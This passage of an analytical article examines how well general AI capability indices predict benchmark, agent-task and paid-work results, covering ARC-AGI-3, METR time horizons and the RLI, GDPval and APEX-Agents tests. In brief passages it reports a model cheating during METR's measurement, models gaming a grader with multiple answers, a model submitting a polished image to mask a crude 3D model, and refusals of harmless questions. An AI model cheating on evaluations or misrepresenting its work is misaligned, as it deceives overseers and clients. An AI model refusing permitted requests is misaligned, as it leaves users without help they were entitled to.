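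The effect was just as large for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none" scored 96.7% on the adapted setup, 34 points more than it scored with maximum effort on the standard one. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures come from different setups.

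ARC Prize defends the standard setup because it treats all developers' models alike, and it now publishes both standard and adapted results. The adapted figure is more useful to a buyer who will use a model in its developer's own software, while the standard one is better for comparing models under equal conditions. The standard conditions changed during the year, however. Around the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5%, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next.

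Scaffolds can't be the whole explanation, because on the standard setup OpenAI's best score still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

Targeted training may account for part of the rest. ARC Prize believes that developers' models had trained heavily, intentionally or not, on puzzles like those in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. While solving one of these puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 referred in its reasoning to the benchmark's number code for colours, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the benchmark or the code. The designers made ARC-AGI-3's private games harder than the public ones and different in kind, but a developer could still generate thousands of similar games and train on those. ARC Prize tries to exclude specially prepared systems from its official leaderboard, but it can't inspect the training data of commercial models.

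Of the 19 entries, seven scored above 70%, all from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Ten scored about 10% or less, including the latest from xAI, DeepSeek and Meta. This split fits targeted training quite well, since it would appear if those three rich companies had prepared for the test and the others hadn't. It would also appear if the games required a level of general ability that only the three companies' models had reached.

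The gap between two Anthropic models released nine days apart is some evidence for general ability. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72.4%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. If practice on similar games were enough to score well, Haiku should have done well too, unless Anthropic gave such practice only to its larger models. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomly generated challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended, though the game's predecessor was well known.

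In the spring, ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Both models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for, and both mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or other games they knew. Their scores were almost equal, at 0.43% and 0.18%, but their weaknesses differed. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 kept considering new theories without acting on any. By September, records of play showed GPT-6 Astra writing out the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and using it to plan its moves. Better general reasoning would produce this change, but so would practice on similar games.

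ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. The result is less useful for answering Burnham's question than it looks, because the first scores were too low to rank the models, and by the time the scores had spread out, developers had had months to prepare.

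### Easy questions that models get wrong

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues) tests novelty with questions so elementary that few developers would think to train for them. One asks how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all, and 58% of the questions include an image. People working alone and without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions in these families correctly.

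Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The best five got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try, which is better than the average person. The researchers also measured how often a model got all four questions in a family right four times in a row, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. If errors were random, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of families, so the models' failures are concentrated on particular questions.

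General scores poorly predict the order at the top of this table. Claude Fable 5.2, first on both aggregate indices, came ninth with 73.7%, while GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. Fable 5.2 sometimes refused harmless questions or ran out of space, but counting all such cases as correct would move it up only one place. Its main weakness was images. Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. The smallest models still came last, so a general score would have separated the strongest models from the weakest.

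More reasoning didn't help much with images. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3 on visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which tested models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also reports consistent weaknesses in perception.

A forecaster with no model scores on a new task could be misled about the level by how hard people find it. Across 19 types of question in the exam, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, so the types people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people, but models did relatively badly on them.

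The correlation would probably be less negative for everyday tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of models had failed, so the exam exaggerates models' weaknesses. But 16 of the 18 models came out after the questions were complete and still failed in similar ways, so the weakness isn't limited to the models used to choose the questions.

### Other games and odd tasks

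Two unusual tests were already in the data that Burnham analysed. *WeirdML* asks models to build machine-learning systems for strange, unfamiliar datasets, and Balrog is a collection of video games. Their weights on his general component were 0.26 and 0.27, in the middle of the twelve largest. If he put all the scores on a common scale first, these weights correspond to correlations with the component of about 0.8. (The component explains half the variance of at least 18 tests, or about nine tests' worth, and multiplying each weight by the square root of nine gives 0.78 and 0.81.)

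That agrees with the deep view's forecast, but the figures are somewhat inflated because each test helped define the component it is compared with. WeirdML also covers nearly three years of models. In *WeirdML Time Horizons*, the length of task models can handle rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so release date alone would produce a high correlation.

Comparing models with nearly equal general scores removes most of that effect, and chess puzzles then give a less favourable result. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that the model, with an index value of 156, solved 21% of the puzzles, while an OpenAI model at 157 solved 60%. In Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, that model scored 14% with an index value of 152, and an OpenAI model at 151 scored 48%. Someone who had only the index values would have expected nearly equal scores in both comparisons. However,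 chess is not a new kind of task, so the gaps may reflect what each company trained for.

Mystery Game Puzzles, a newer benchmark on the same pages, shows most clearly the difference between predicting how models rank and predicting what they score. Three successive Claude models with index values of 148, 152 and 156 scored 17%, 22% and 25%, in the order the index predicts. An S-curve through the first and last of these points gives 48% for a model at 173, the highest index value at the time, but the record by then was 90%. Developers may have trained for such puzzles in the meantime, or the scores may never have followed that curve.

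General scores can also rise while one ability stays flat. Bogaart and colleagues describe EBR-bench, a test Epoch introduced in July 2026 to measure whether models improve with experience as they repeatedly play the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch found little evidence that they did, at a time when the best models' index values were rising by 14 points a year. Most benchmarks behind the index have a model start fresh on every task, so a model could gain many points without getting better at learning from previous attempts.

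## From general scores to agent tasks

Learning from earlier attempts also matters within a single long task. Someone repairing a program tries a fix, sees a test fail, works out why and tries again. In an agent task, a model does this with tools over many steps, whereas most of the older benchmarks behind the Epoch index require a single answer.

Small differences in accuracy per step can become large differences in success on long tasks. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and any error makes the whole task fail, it will complete a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it will complete only 13%. A test of single answers might not detect the one-point difference in accuracy, but it leads to a gap of more than 20 points in completion rates. The ability to recover from errors has an equally large effect. A model that errs on 2% of steps but notices and repairs half of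 its errors does as well as the 99% model, and a test that stops at the first answer doesn't measure that ability.

The result also depends on the scaffold. In ReAct, one of the simplest, the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. METR's Triframe adds stages before each action. One copy of the model generates strategic advice, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. Commercial scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex include long instructions and to-do lists, and each company has tuned its scaffold to its own models.

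In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), this tuning made no clear difference. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5% for GPT-5. Some behavior in the commercial scaffolds suits working with a person better than working alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering more help, though there was no user.

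In other comparisons, the scaffold had a large effect. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, and it solved about 33%. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Such scaffolds often use more computation and contain instructions written for the benchmark, such as separate prompts for finding the bug and writing tests. A capability score describes only the model, so a forecaster can't use it to predict a success rate on agent tasks without also specifying the scaffold.

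### How METR measures the time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's performance on agent tasks by how long those tasks take humans. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon isn't how long the model itself works, since models usually finish much faster than people.

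The current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt many of them and averages their successful times. For the others, it estimates the time. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits the curve given in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026):

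chance of success = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how fast its success rate falls as tasks get longer. This has the same form as the Epoch formula, with log t as the difficulty, but the slope varies by model instead of by benchmark.

The slope can affect which model seems better. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope (β) of 0.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro has horizons of 6.4 hours and 90 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.95. By these estimates, Opus is ahead on tasks longer than about two hours and Gemini on shorter ones, although both gaps are within METR's margins of error.

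The method has a large advantage for forecasting because human working time provides an estimate of a new task's difficulty before any model has tried it. But the estimate holds only on average. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

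A model's chance of success can also differ between fields on tasks that take people equally long. METR found similar horizons for mathematics and software, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. A forecaster who knows that an insurance claim takes a person two hours therefore can't use the software curve to estimate a model's chance of completing it.

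One number per model predicts performance well across METR's own tasks. One of its researchers compared several curves by hiding each family of similar tasks in turn and predicting a model's results on it from the other families. The curve that predicted best gave all models the same slope, so they differed only in h. The hidden families weren't used to fit the curve, but they were still mostly technical tasks with automatic scoring.

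### Converting the index into a time horizon

Ho and colleagues tested whether their capability score predicts the time horizons METR has measured for AI models. They fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the time horizon, using a random 60% or so of those models, and kept the rest for checking. They report an R² of 0.85. This appears to be the figure for the held-out models, because a footnote compares it with the "test" R² of individual benchmarks. They treat METR's results as outside data, separate from the 38 benchmarks used to calculate the score.

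The aggregate did better than most single benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data to be compared, and their median R² was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², so its predictions were less accurate than using the average horizon for every model, even though its tasks resemble METR's. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but from only about ten models.

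With the horizon in minutes, the fitted line is

horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The table applies it to capabilities published in the paper and compares the results with METR's original measurements, before it enlarged the task set.

| Model | Capability C | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 56 minutes |
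| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 109 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 138 minutes |

The formula distinguishes models that can do minutes of work from those that can do hours. Both Claude models did better than the formula predicts from their general scores, Opus 4 by a factor of two, which fits Burnham's finding that Claude models are relatively strong at agent tasks. The line was fitted using some of these models, so the table shows how well it matches known results rather than how well it forecasts.

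The formula also gets the overall trend about right. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, which implies that the horizon doubles about every four months. METR's current estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 is 129 days.

Forecasts for a single model are less certain. A rise of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the published index, doubles the predicted horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro an index of 154.0, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. Even with a perfect formula, the top of that range would imply a horizon nearly three times as long as the bottom.

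### Forecasts published before the results

A stricter test compares METR's measurements with forecasts published beforehand. In December 2025, Epoch AI used its index to predict horizons for three new models. Mordi reported the predictions. *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2025) also reported them, five days before METR added the first of the three models to its results.

In February 2026 another forecaster added four newer benchmarks to the index and fitted the relation to eight recent models. At first the method put Claude Opus 4.6 far ahead of GPT-5.3-Codex, mainly because Opus scored high on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The forecaster suspected that both companies had published their most flattering results, and guessed 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex. Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, and adding it changed the estimated difficulty of two benchmarks enough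 to move Codex slightly ahead of Opus. Gemini led with 11 hours. METR published its figures for Opus and Codex on the day of that revision and its figure for Gemini in April.

*Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, gives the last forecast in the table. It uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes extra internal benchmarks. The consultant read the index values off a published chart. The measured values in the table are mostly from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file in October 2026. The values for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.3-Codex may not include a correction that METR made in March.

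| Model and success rate | Forecast | Measured (95% interval) | Measured ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, 50% | 2.6 hours | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.2, 50% | 3.5 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 50% | 4.9 hours | 4.0 hours | 0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 50% | 8.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 50% | 8.25 hours | 6.5 hours | 0.8 |
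| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50% | 11 hours | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 0.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% | 5.5 hours | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 0.6 |

Epoch's forecasts were all within a factor of two, for a quantity that has grown from seconds to hours, but a much simpler method would have done nearly as well in December. The record at the time was 2.9 hours, held by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Predicting that each of the next three models would match that record would have been off by factors of 1.7, 2.0 and 1.4, compared with 1.9, 1.7 and 1.2 for Epoch's forecasts.

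The forecasts did worse at ranking the models. The line Epoch used for its predictions had an R² of 0.92 across earlier models, but it ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and Opus 4.5 last. METR measured GPT-5.2 first and Gemini last, so only one of the three pairs was in the right order. In February the guess correctly put Opus 4.6 ahead of Codex, but the revised method reversed the order of all three models, although Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly tied. Such mistakes are likely when the range is narrow, and the measured horizons in each group of three differed by less than a factor of two.

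The forecast for Claude Mythos Preview was clearly higher than METR's result, but the two figures describe different versions of the model. The forecast used Anthropic's index value for the version launched on 7 April, while METR had tested a version from February or March. In *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, the consultant points out that the UK AI Security Institute found a substantial gap between an early version and the launched one on cybersecurity tests. The difference between versions could explain the error, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the method. The forecast also depended on which benchmarks went into the index. When Anthropic recalculated its index from 11 evaluations instead of 25, the consultant's estimate for the launched version fell from 5.5 to 4.6 hours.

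### How uncertain the measured horizons are

Part of the error in these forecasts comes from the measurements. METR first reported 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6. It then found that its fitting program had included a penalty that made the curves too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the figure to 12.0 hours.

Using only the private tasks lowers the estimate further, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that difference comes from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 passed between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed between 86% and 100% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores genuine. A forecast of 8.7 hours would have been too low by a factor of 1.4 on one reasonable choice of tasks and too high by a factor of 1.2 on the other.

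The task lengths are uncertain too. METR's researcher estimated that 80% of individual human completion times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of estimates made without a completion time are within a factor of four. People had completed only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The longest listed times are therefore probably too long, which raises the horizons of the strongest models.

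Changing the task set can also change a model's time horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11% on the enlarged task set. Epoch made its December forecasts while the old set was in use, so the new tasks may explain some of its underestimate for GPT-5.2. The conversion from an index to a time horizon is valid only for the task set it was based on.

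Later models have made the forecasts nearly impossible to check. METR treats 50% horizons above 16 hours as unreliable because only five of its tasks are that long. By early 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the enlarged task set as nearly saturated. METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June failed because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours with the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours with them excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes. METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. A general score can't predict such a result, because the result depends on how the model reaches the goal as well as on what it can do.

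### Forecasting agent benchmarks a year ahead

Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the benchmark scores of models that didn't exist yet. Their method uses a straight line to predict a general measure of ability from release date, then an S-curve to convert that measure into a benchmark score. For the general measure, they considered the first principal component of benchmark scores, as Ruan and colleagues did, and the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

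They tested both on 38 existing models and six benchmarks of ordinary questions and instructions. Each time, they fitted the curves to older models, predicted the scores of newer ones, and left the target benchmark out of the principal component. Predictions from a new model's known general score were typically off by 6.8 percentage points with the principal component and 8.0 with the Elo rating, compared with 14.6 for predictions from release date alone.

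Forecasting from the date is harder because the general score must also be forecast. For the best models of each period, the typical error was 8.2 points for forecasts that first predicted the principal component, 9.5 for those that first predicted the Elo rating, and 12.5 for those made directly from the date. The general measures therefore reduced the error, but the S-curves relied on older models' scores on the target benchmark, which don't exist for a new type of task.

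For agent tasks, Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo rating because it was available for nearly all leading models. In early 2025 they published these forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.73 | – |

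Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, about six points below the forecast for the best scaffolds. That is good accuracy for a forecast made a year in advance. Pimpale and colleagues had expected any error to be an underestimate, because their method ignored the growing amount of computation that models use while working on a task. The forecast may have been too high because it assumed that scores can reach 100%, although faulty tasks can keep even a perfect model below that.

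The two SWE-bench forecasts differ by 33 points, while the score rose by about 19 points in a year, from the 62.2% that the best scaffold achieved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Someone who predicted general ability perfectly but assumed the wrong scaffold would therefore have made a larger error than someone who assumed no progress.

The RE-Bench forecast is harder to check because METR's later pass rates aren't on the same scale, on which a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. But the jump between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 happened in about three months. A smooth curve based on release dates can't predict a jump like that, so its accuracy in any particular month is partly luck.

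### Whether one agent test predicts another

The evidence is mixed on whether agents that do well on one agent test also do well on others, as they should if agent tasks draw on a common ability. Bandel and colleagues found rank correlations between 0.32 and 0.85 across six agent benchmarks, in an analysis cited in *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026). At a correlation of 0.32, two benchmarks put about 61% of pairs of agents in the same order, and at 0.85 about 83%. Bandel and colleagues concluded that today's agents are optimised for particular kinds of task and don't generalise robustly. However, the highest correlation is above the median between Epoch's benchmarks, so some agent tests do agree closely.

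Patel and colleagues report results from a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. Teams could see their rank on a public set of problems, and the organisers then tested the agents on hidden problems. On the planning track, the two rankings correlated at 0.69 among 20 teams, although hidden scores averaged 11.3 points lower than public ones. On the execution track, the correlation was −0.13 among 13 teams.

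The second figure is based on 13 teams, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.45. It has attracted attention because it suggests that the public ranking was useless. Patel and colleagues call the result "suggestive only", but they also count it as partial support for their claim that rankings fail to transfer, and it is too weak to support that claim. The planning result is firmer, and there the ranking transferred fairly well although the scores fell.

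Some disagreement between agent tests comes from confusing models with systems (a model in a particular scaffold). A leaderboard can correctly show which system is best without showing which model is best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks systems and models. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for systems but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models.

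Their formula for ranking models explains why longer tests don't solve this problem:

reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/k + R/(nk))

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models, T the variance from models doing better on some tasks than others, S the variance from models suiting some scaffolds better than others, and R the remaining noise. The test has n tasks and k scaffolds. Suppose that M, T and S are all 1 and R is 3.3. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, reliability is 0.64. Infinitely many tasks would raise it only to 0.67, but keeping 50 tasks and using four scaffolds would raise it to 0.78. On the real benchmarks, unlimited tasks would have added at most 0.10 to reliability.

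The effect of the scaffold varied greatly between benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, again from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce scientific results, and 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, where they use websites. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a range from nearly 0 to 0.58.

This only seems to conflict with Ndzomga's finding, described earlier, that rankings survive a change of scaffold much better than scores do. Ndzomga ranked complete systems, and had each new system's results on some of the benchmark's tasks. The finding means that a short test can rank systems on the full benchmark, not that a model will keep its rank on another scaffold.

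Hardy and colleagues also combined all nine benchmarks into one score per model, adjusted for scaffolds and for which tests each model had taken. Spreading a fixed number of tasks over the nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability of the model ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. They then compared the combined score with four agent benchmarks not used to build it. Kendall's tau averaged 0.79, which means the score ordered about 89% of model pairs correctly. A plain average of the nine benchmarks reached 0.46, or 73% of pairs.

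This is unusually direct evidence that a general score can predict how models rank on agent benchmarks left out of the estimate. It also shows that the way of combining results matters. But the samples were small, with only six or seven models on three of the four benchmarks. Two of the four also closely resemble benchmarks among the original nine, which included 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and an earlier version of the customer-service test τ²-bench. On the other two, which test calls to software functions and work in a command-line terminal, tau was 0.71 and 0.81, each based on seven models.

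## From benchmarks to paid work

Most of the agent tasks described so far have complete instructions and an automatic check on the result. In paid work, the client's brief is often incomplete, some of the missing information is in an old email or a colleague's memory, and the client judges the result. Three benchmarks reproduce some of these conditions.

### Three tests built on paid work

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients on Upwork, an online marketplace. One project was to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, with only photographs to work from. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the developers collected 550 projects and kept those that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. They left out work that involves talking to the client, physical labour or a long wait for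 results. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Human judges compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work. The automation rate is the share they accept. Scale AI reports 94.4% agreement between judges, but this is weak evidence of reliability, because the judges were rejecting nearly everything at the time. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of projects would agree about as often.

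OpenAI's GDPval covers more kinds of work. Experts in 44 occupations wrote 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts compare the model's output with a professional's, and the score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

In *APEX–Agents* (the AI Productivity Index for Agents), Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) introduced a test based on the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The researchers work at Mercor, which sells expert-written tasks for testing and training models. Professionals spent five to ten days building each of 33 "worlds", folders of files from an imagined project, and then wrote 480 tasks about them. In one task, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using files that also include another client's papers. A language model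 grades the answers against an expert's checklist.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed all three tests for Epoch AI in February and is the source of most of the details below.

| | RLI | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of tasks | Completed freelance projects | Written by experts | Written by experts |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
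| Information supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much irrelevant material too |
| Grader | People | People | A language model |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Best score, autumn 2026 | 41.3% | 88.3% | 84.2% |

*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the 41.3% that Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The other two autumn figures, for Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Carbon, are from Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. Mercor did its own run of GDPval on 213 of the public tasks, so its figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 74%.

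### Whether models rank as their general scores predict

The RLI has results for eight models whose Epoch index values appear in earlier sections or in Hinchcliffe's article.

| Model | ECI | RLI |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 146 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 152 | 3.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 156 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 161 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 20.8% |
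| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

The index predicted the order of the eight models with a rank correlation of 0.93, but release date predicted it slightly better, at 0.98. The correlation is therefore weaker support for the deep view than it seems. The ranks of the lowest-scoring models are also unreliable because they can depend on a single project. GPT-5, for example, completed four projects and Gemini 3 Pro three.

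The index was much worse at predicting the level of the scores. In July, a forecaster could have drawn the Epoch S-curve through the results for Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. That curve would have predicted 66% for a model with an index score of 169 and 89% for one at 174, two to three times the actual scores. Even GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 under the earlier version of the index would have given a forecast of 45%. The curve was too steep partly because the testers had improved the scaffold between the two results.

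Comparing models released within a few months of one another removes most of the effect of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five models with scores between 60.9 and 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis index, along with their results on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.2. Most of the disagreement comes from the GPT-6 Astra model, which is fourth on the index but first on AutomationBench. Without it, the correlation is 0.8. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so we would expect this result under the contingent view.

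GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, has almost the same index score (60.9 against 61.2) but completed only 18.1% of AutomationBench, compared with Astra's 41.4%. The gap was smaller when Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of the test, in which Sol scored 60% and Astra 69%. On an adapted GDPval, Artificial Analysis found that Astra scored about 45 rating points below Sol, which means a judge would prefer Sol's work in about 56% of comparisons. Each model is therefore better at some paid work, but we can't tell from their nearly equal general scores which model is better at which work.

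The current leaders show the same pattern. Fable 5.2 is first on both aggregate indices but third on APEX-Agents, with 80.1%, although the margins of error are wide enough that it could be the best. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 11 fields such as chip design and law, but reports that it is bad at software engineering. Even an average of work tests would therefore mislead a buyer who needs a model for software engineering.

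### Why one model scores 98% on one test and 20% on another

Claude Opus 5.5 took all of the following tests. Mercor published every score except the one for the RLI.

| Test | What the model must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software so that it passes automated tests | 98.2% |
| GDPval, public tasks | Produce office documents | 88.3% |
| GDPval Extended | The same kind of work, in tasks newly written by Mercor | 75.8% |
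| FrontierCode | Write code that a project would adopt | 54.6% |
| Physical-Engineering's Last Exam | Produce designs a licensed reviewer would approve | 48.3% |
| RLI | Complete a freelance project that a client would accept | 21.3% |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a whole program from its documentation | 20.0% |

These results are consistent with a single general ability, because the tests can differ in difficulty, but the differences are large. If every test had a slope of 3, Epoch's formula would put SWE-bench Verified and the RLI about 1.8 units of difficulty apart, which is more than three years of progress at the rate Epoch measured in 2025.

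Some of the spread in scores comes from different definitions of success. The maintainers in METR's review would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the automated tests. Maintainers wrote FrontierCode's 150 tasks, and its grading reflects their standards by covering correctness, tests, scope and the project's conventions. Stricter grading may not explain the whole 44-point gap between FrontierCode and SWE-bench Verified, because their tasks also differ.

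Familiarity with a test probably affects scores too. Mercor wrote 50 new tasks in the style of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Fable 5 fell from 95.9% on the original tasks to 78.7% on the new ones, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 82.9% to 82.7%. Fable's 13-point lead became a four-point deficit, though with only 50 tasks the deficit could be due to chance. New tasks aren't always harder. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 45% on the original questions of Humanity's Last Exam and 71% on Mercor's new ones. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that developers need fresh tasks.

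Another cause is whether the model looks for missing information. In September, Mercor revised APEX-Agents so that some instructions appeared only in emails and old documents, as an employee might have to find out which accounting method the firm prefers. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%, although the prompt had told them that messages might contain relevant context. When they did search, their scores rose considerably. Their low scores therefore reflect a failure to search as much as a lack of ability, and a benchmark that supplies everything in the question can't measure whether a model searches.

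The revision also closed a loophole. The earlier grader checked only whether an answer contained the correct fact, so some models gained points by giving several answers to a question with only one correct answer. In paid work, this would be like a banker giving a client three valuations to choose from, which would not complete the job.

Replacing human graders with a model can distort scores while barely changing how the evaluated models rank. The RLI's automated judge was tuned to match human verdicts on earlier models. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. The judge's ranking of the models still correlated at 0.90 with the human ranking. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an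 image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file.

METR estimates the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take humans, but working time doesn't predict which RLI projects models can complete. Their success rate is no lower on projects that took freelancers longer, and may be slightly higher. Models take minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A forecaster therefore can't use METR's curve to estimate how hard a project will be for a model, which a general score doesn't measure either.

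### Why high scores would not automate a profession

Brand and Burnham expect scores on these tests to rise along with models' real usefulness, but they don't think a perfect score would mean a model could replace a banker or a designer. All three tests give the model one prompt and grade one set of outputs, whereas real clients change their minds, answer questions and comment on drafts. The tasks also lack the context of a company's policies and strategy, and removing confidential details may have simplified their data. About 5% of the GDPval tasks ask about events that were still in the future but have since happened, so a model with web access can look up the outcome.

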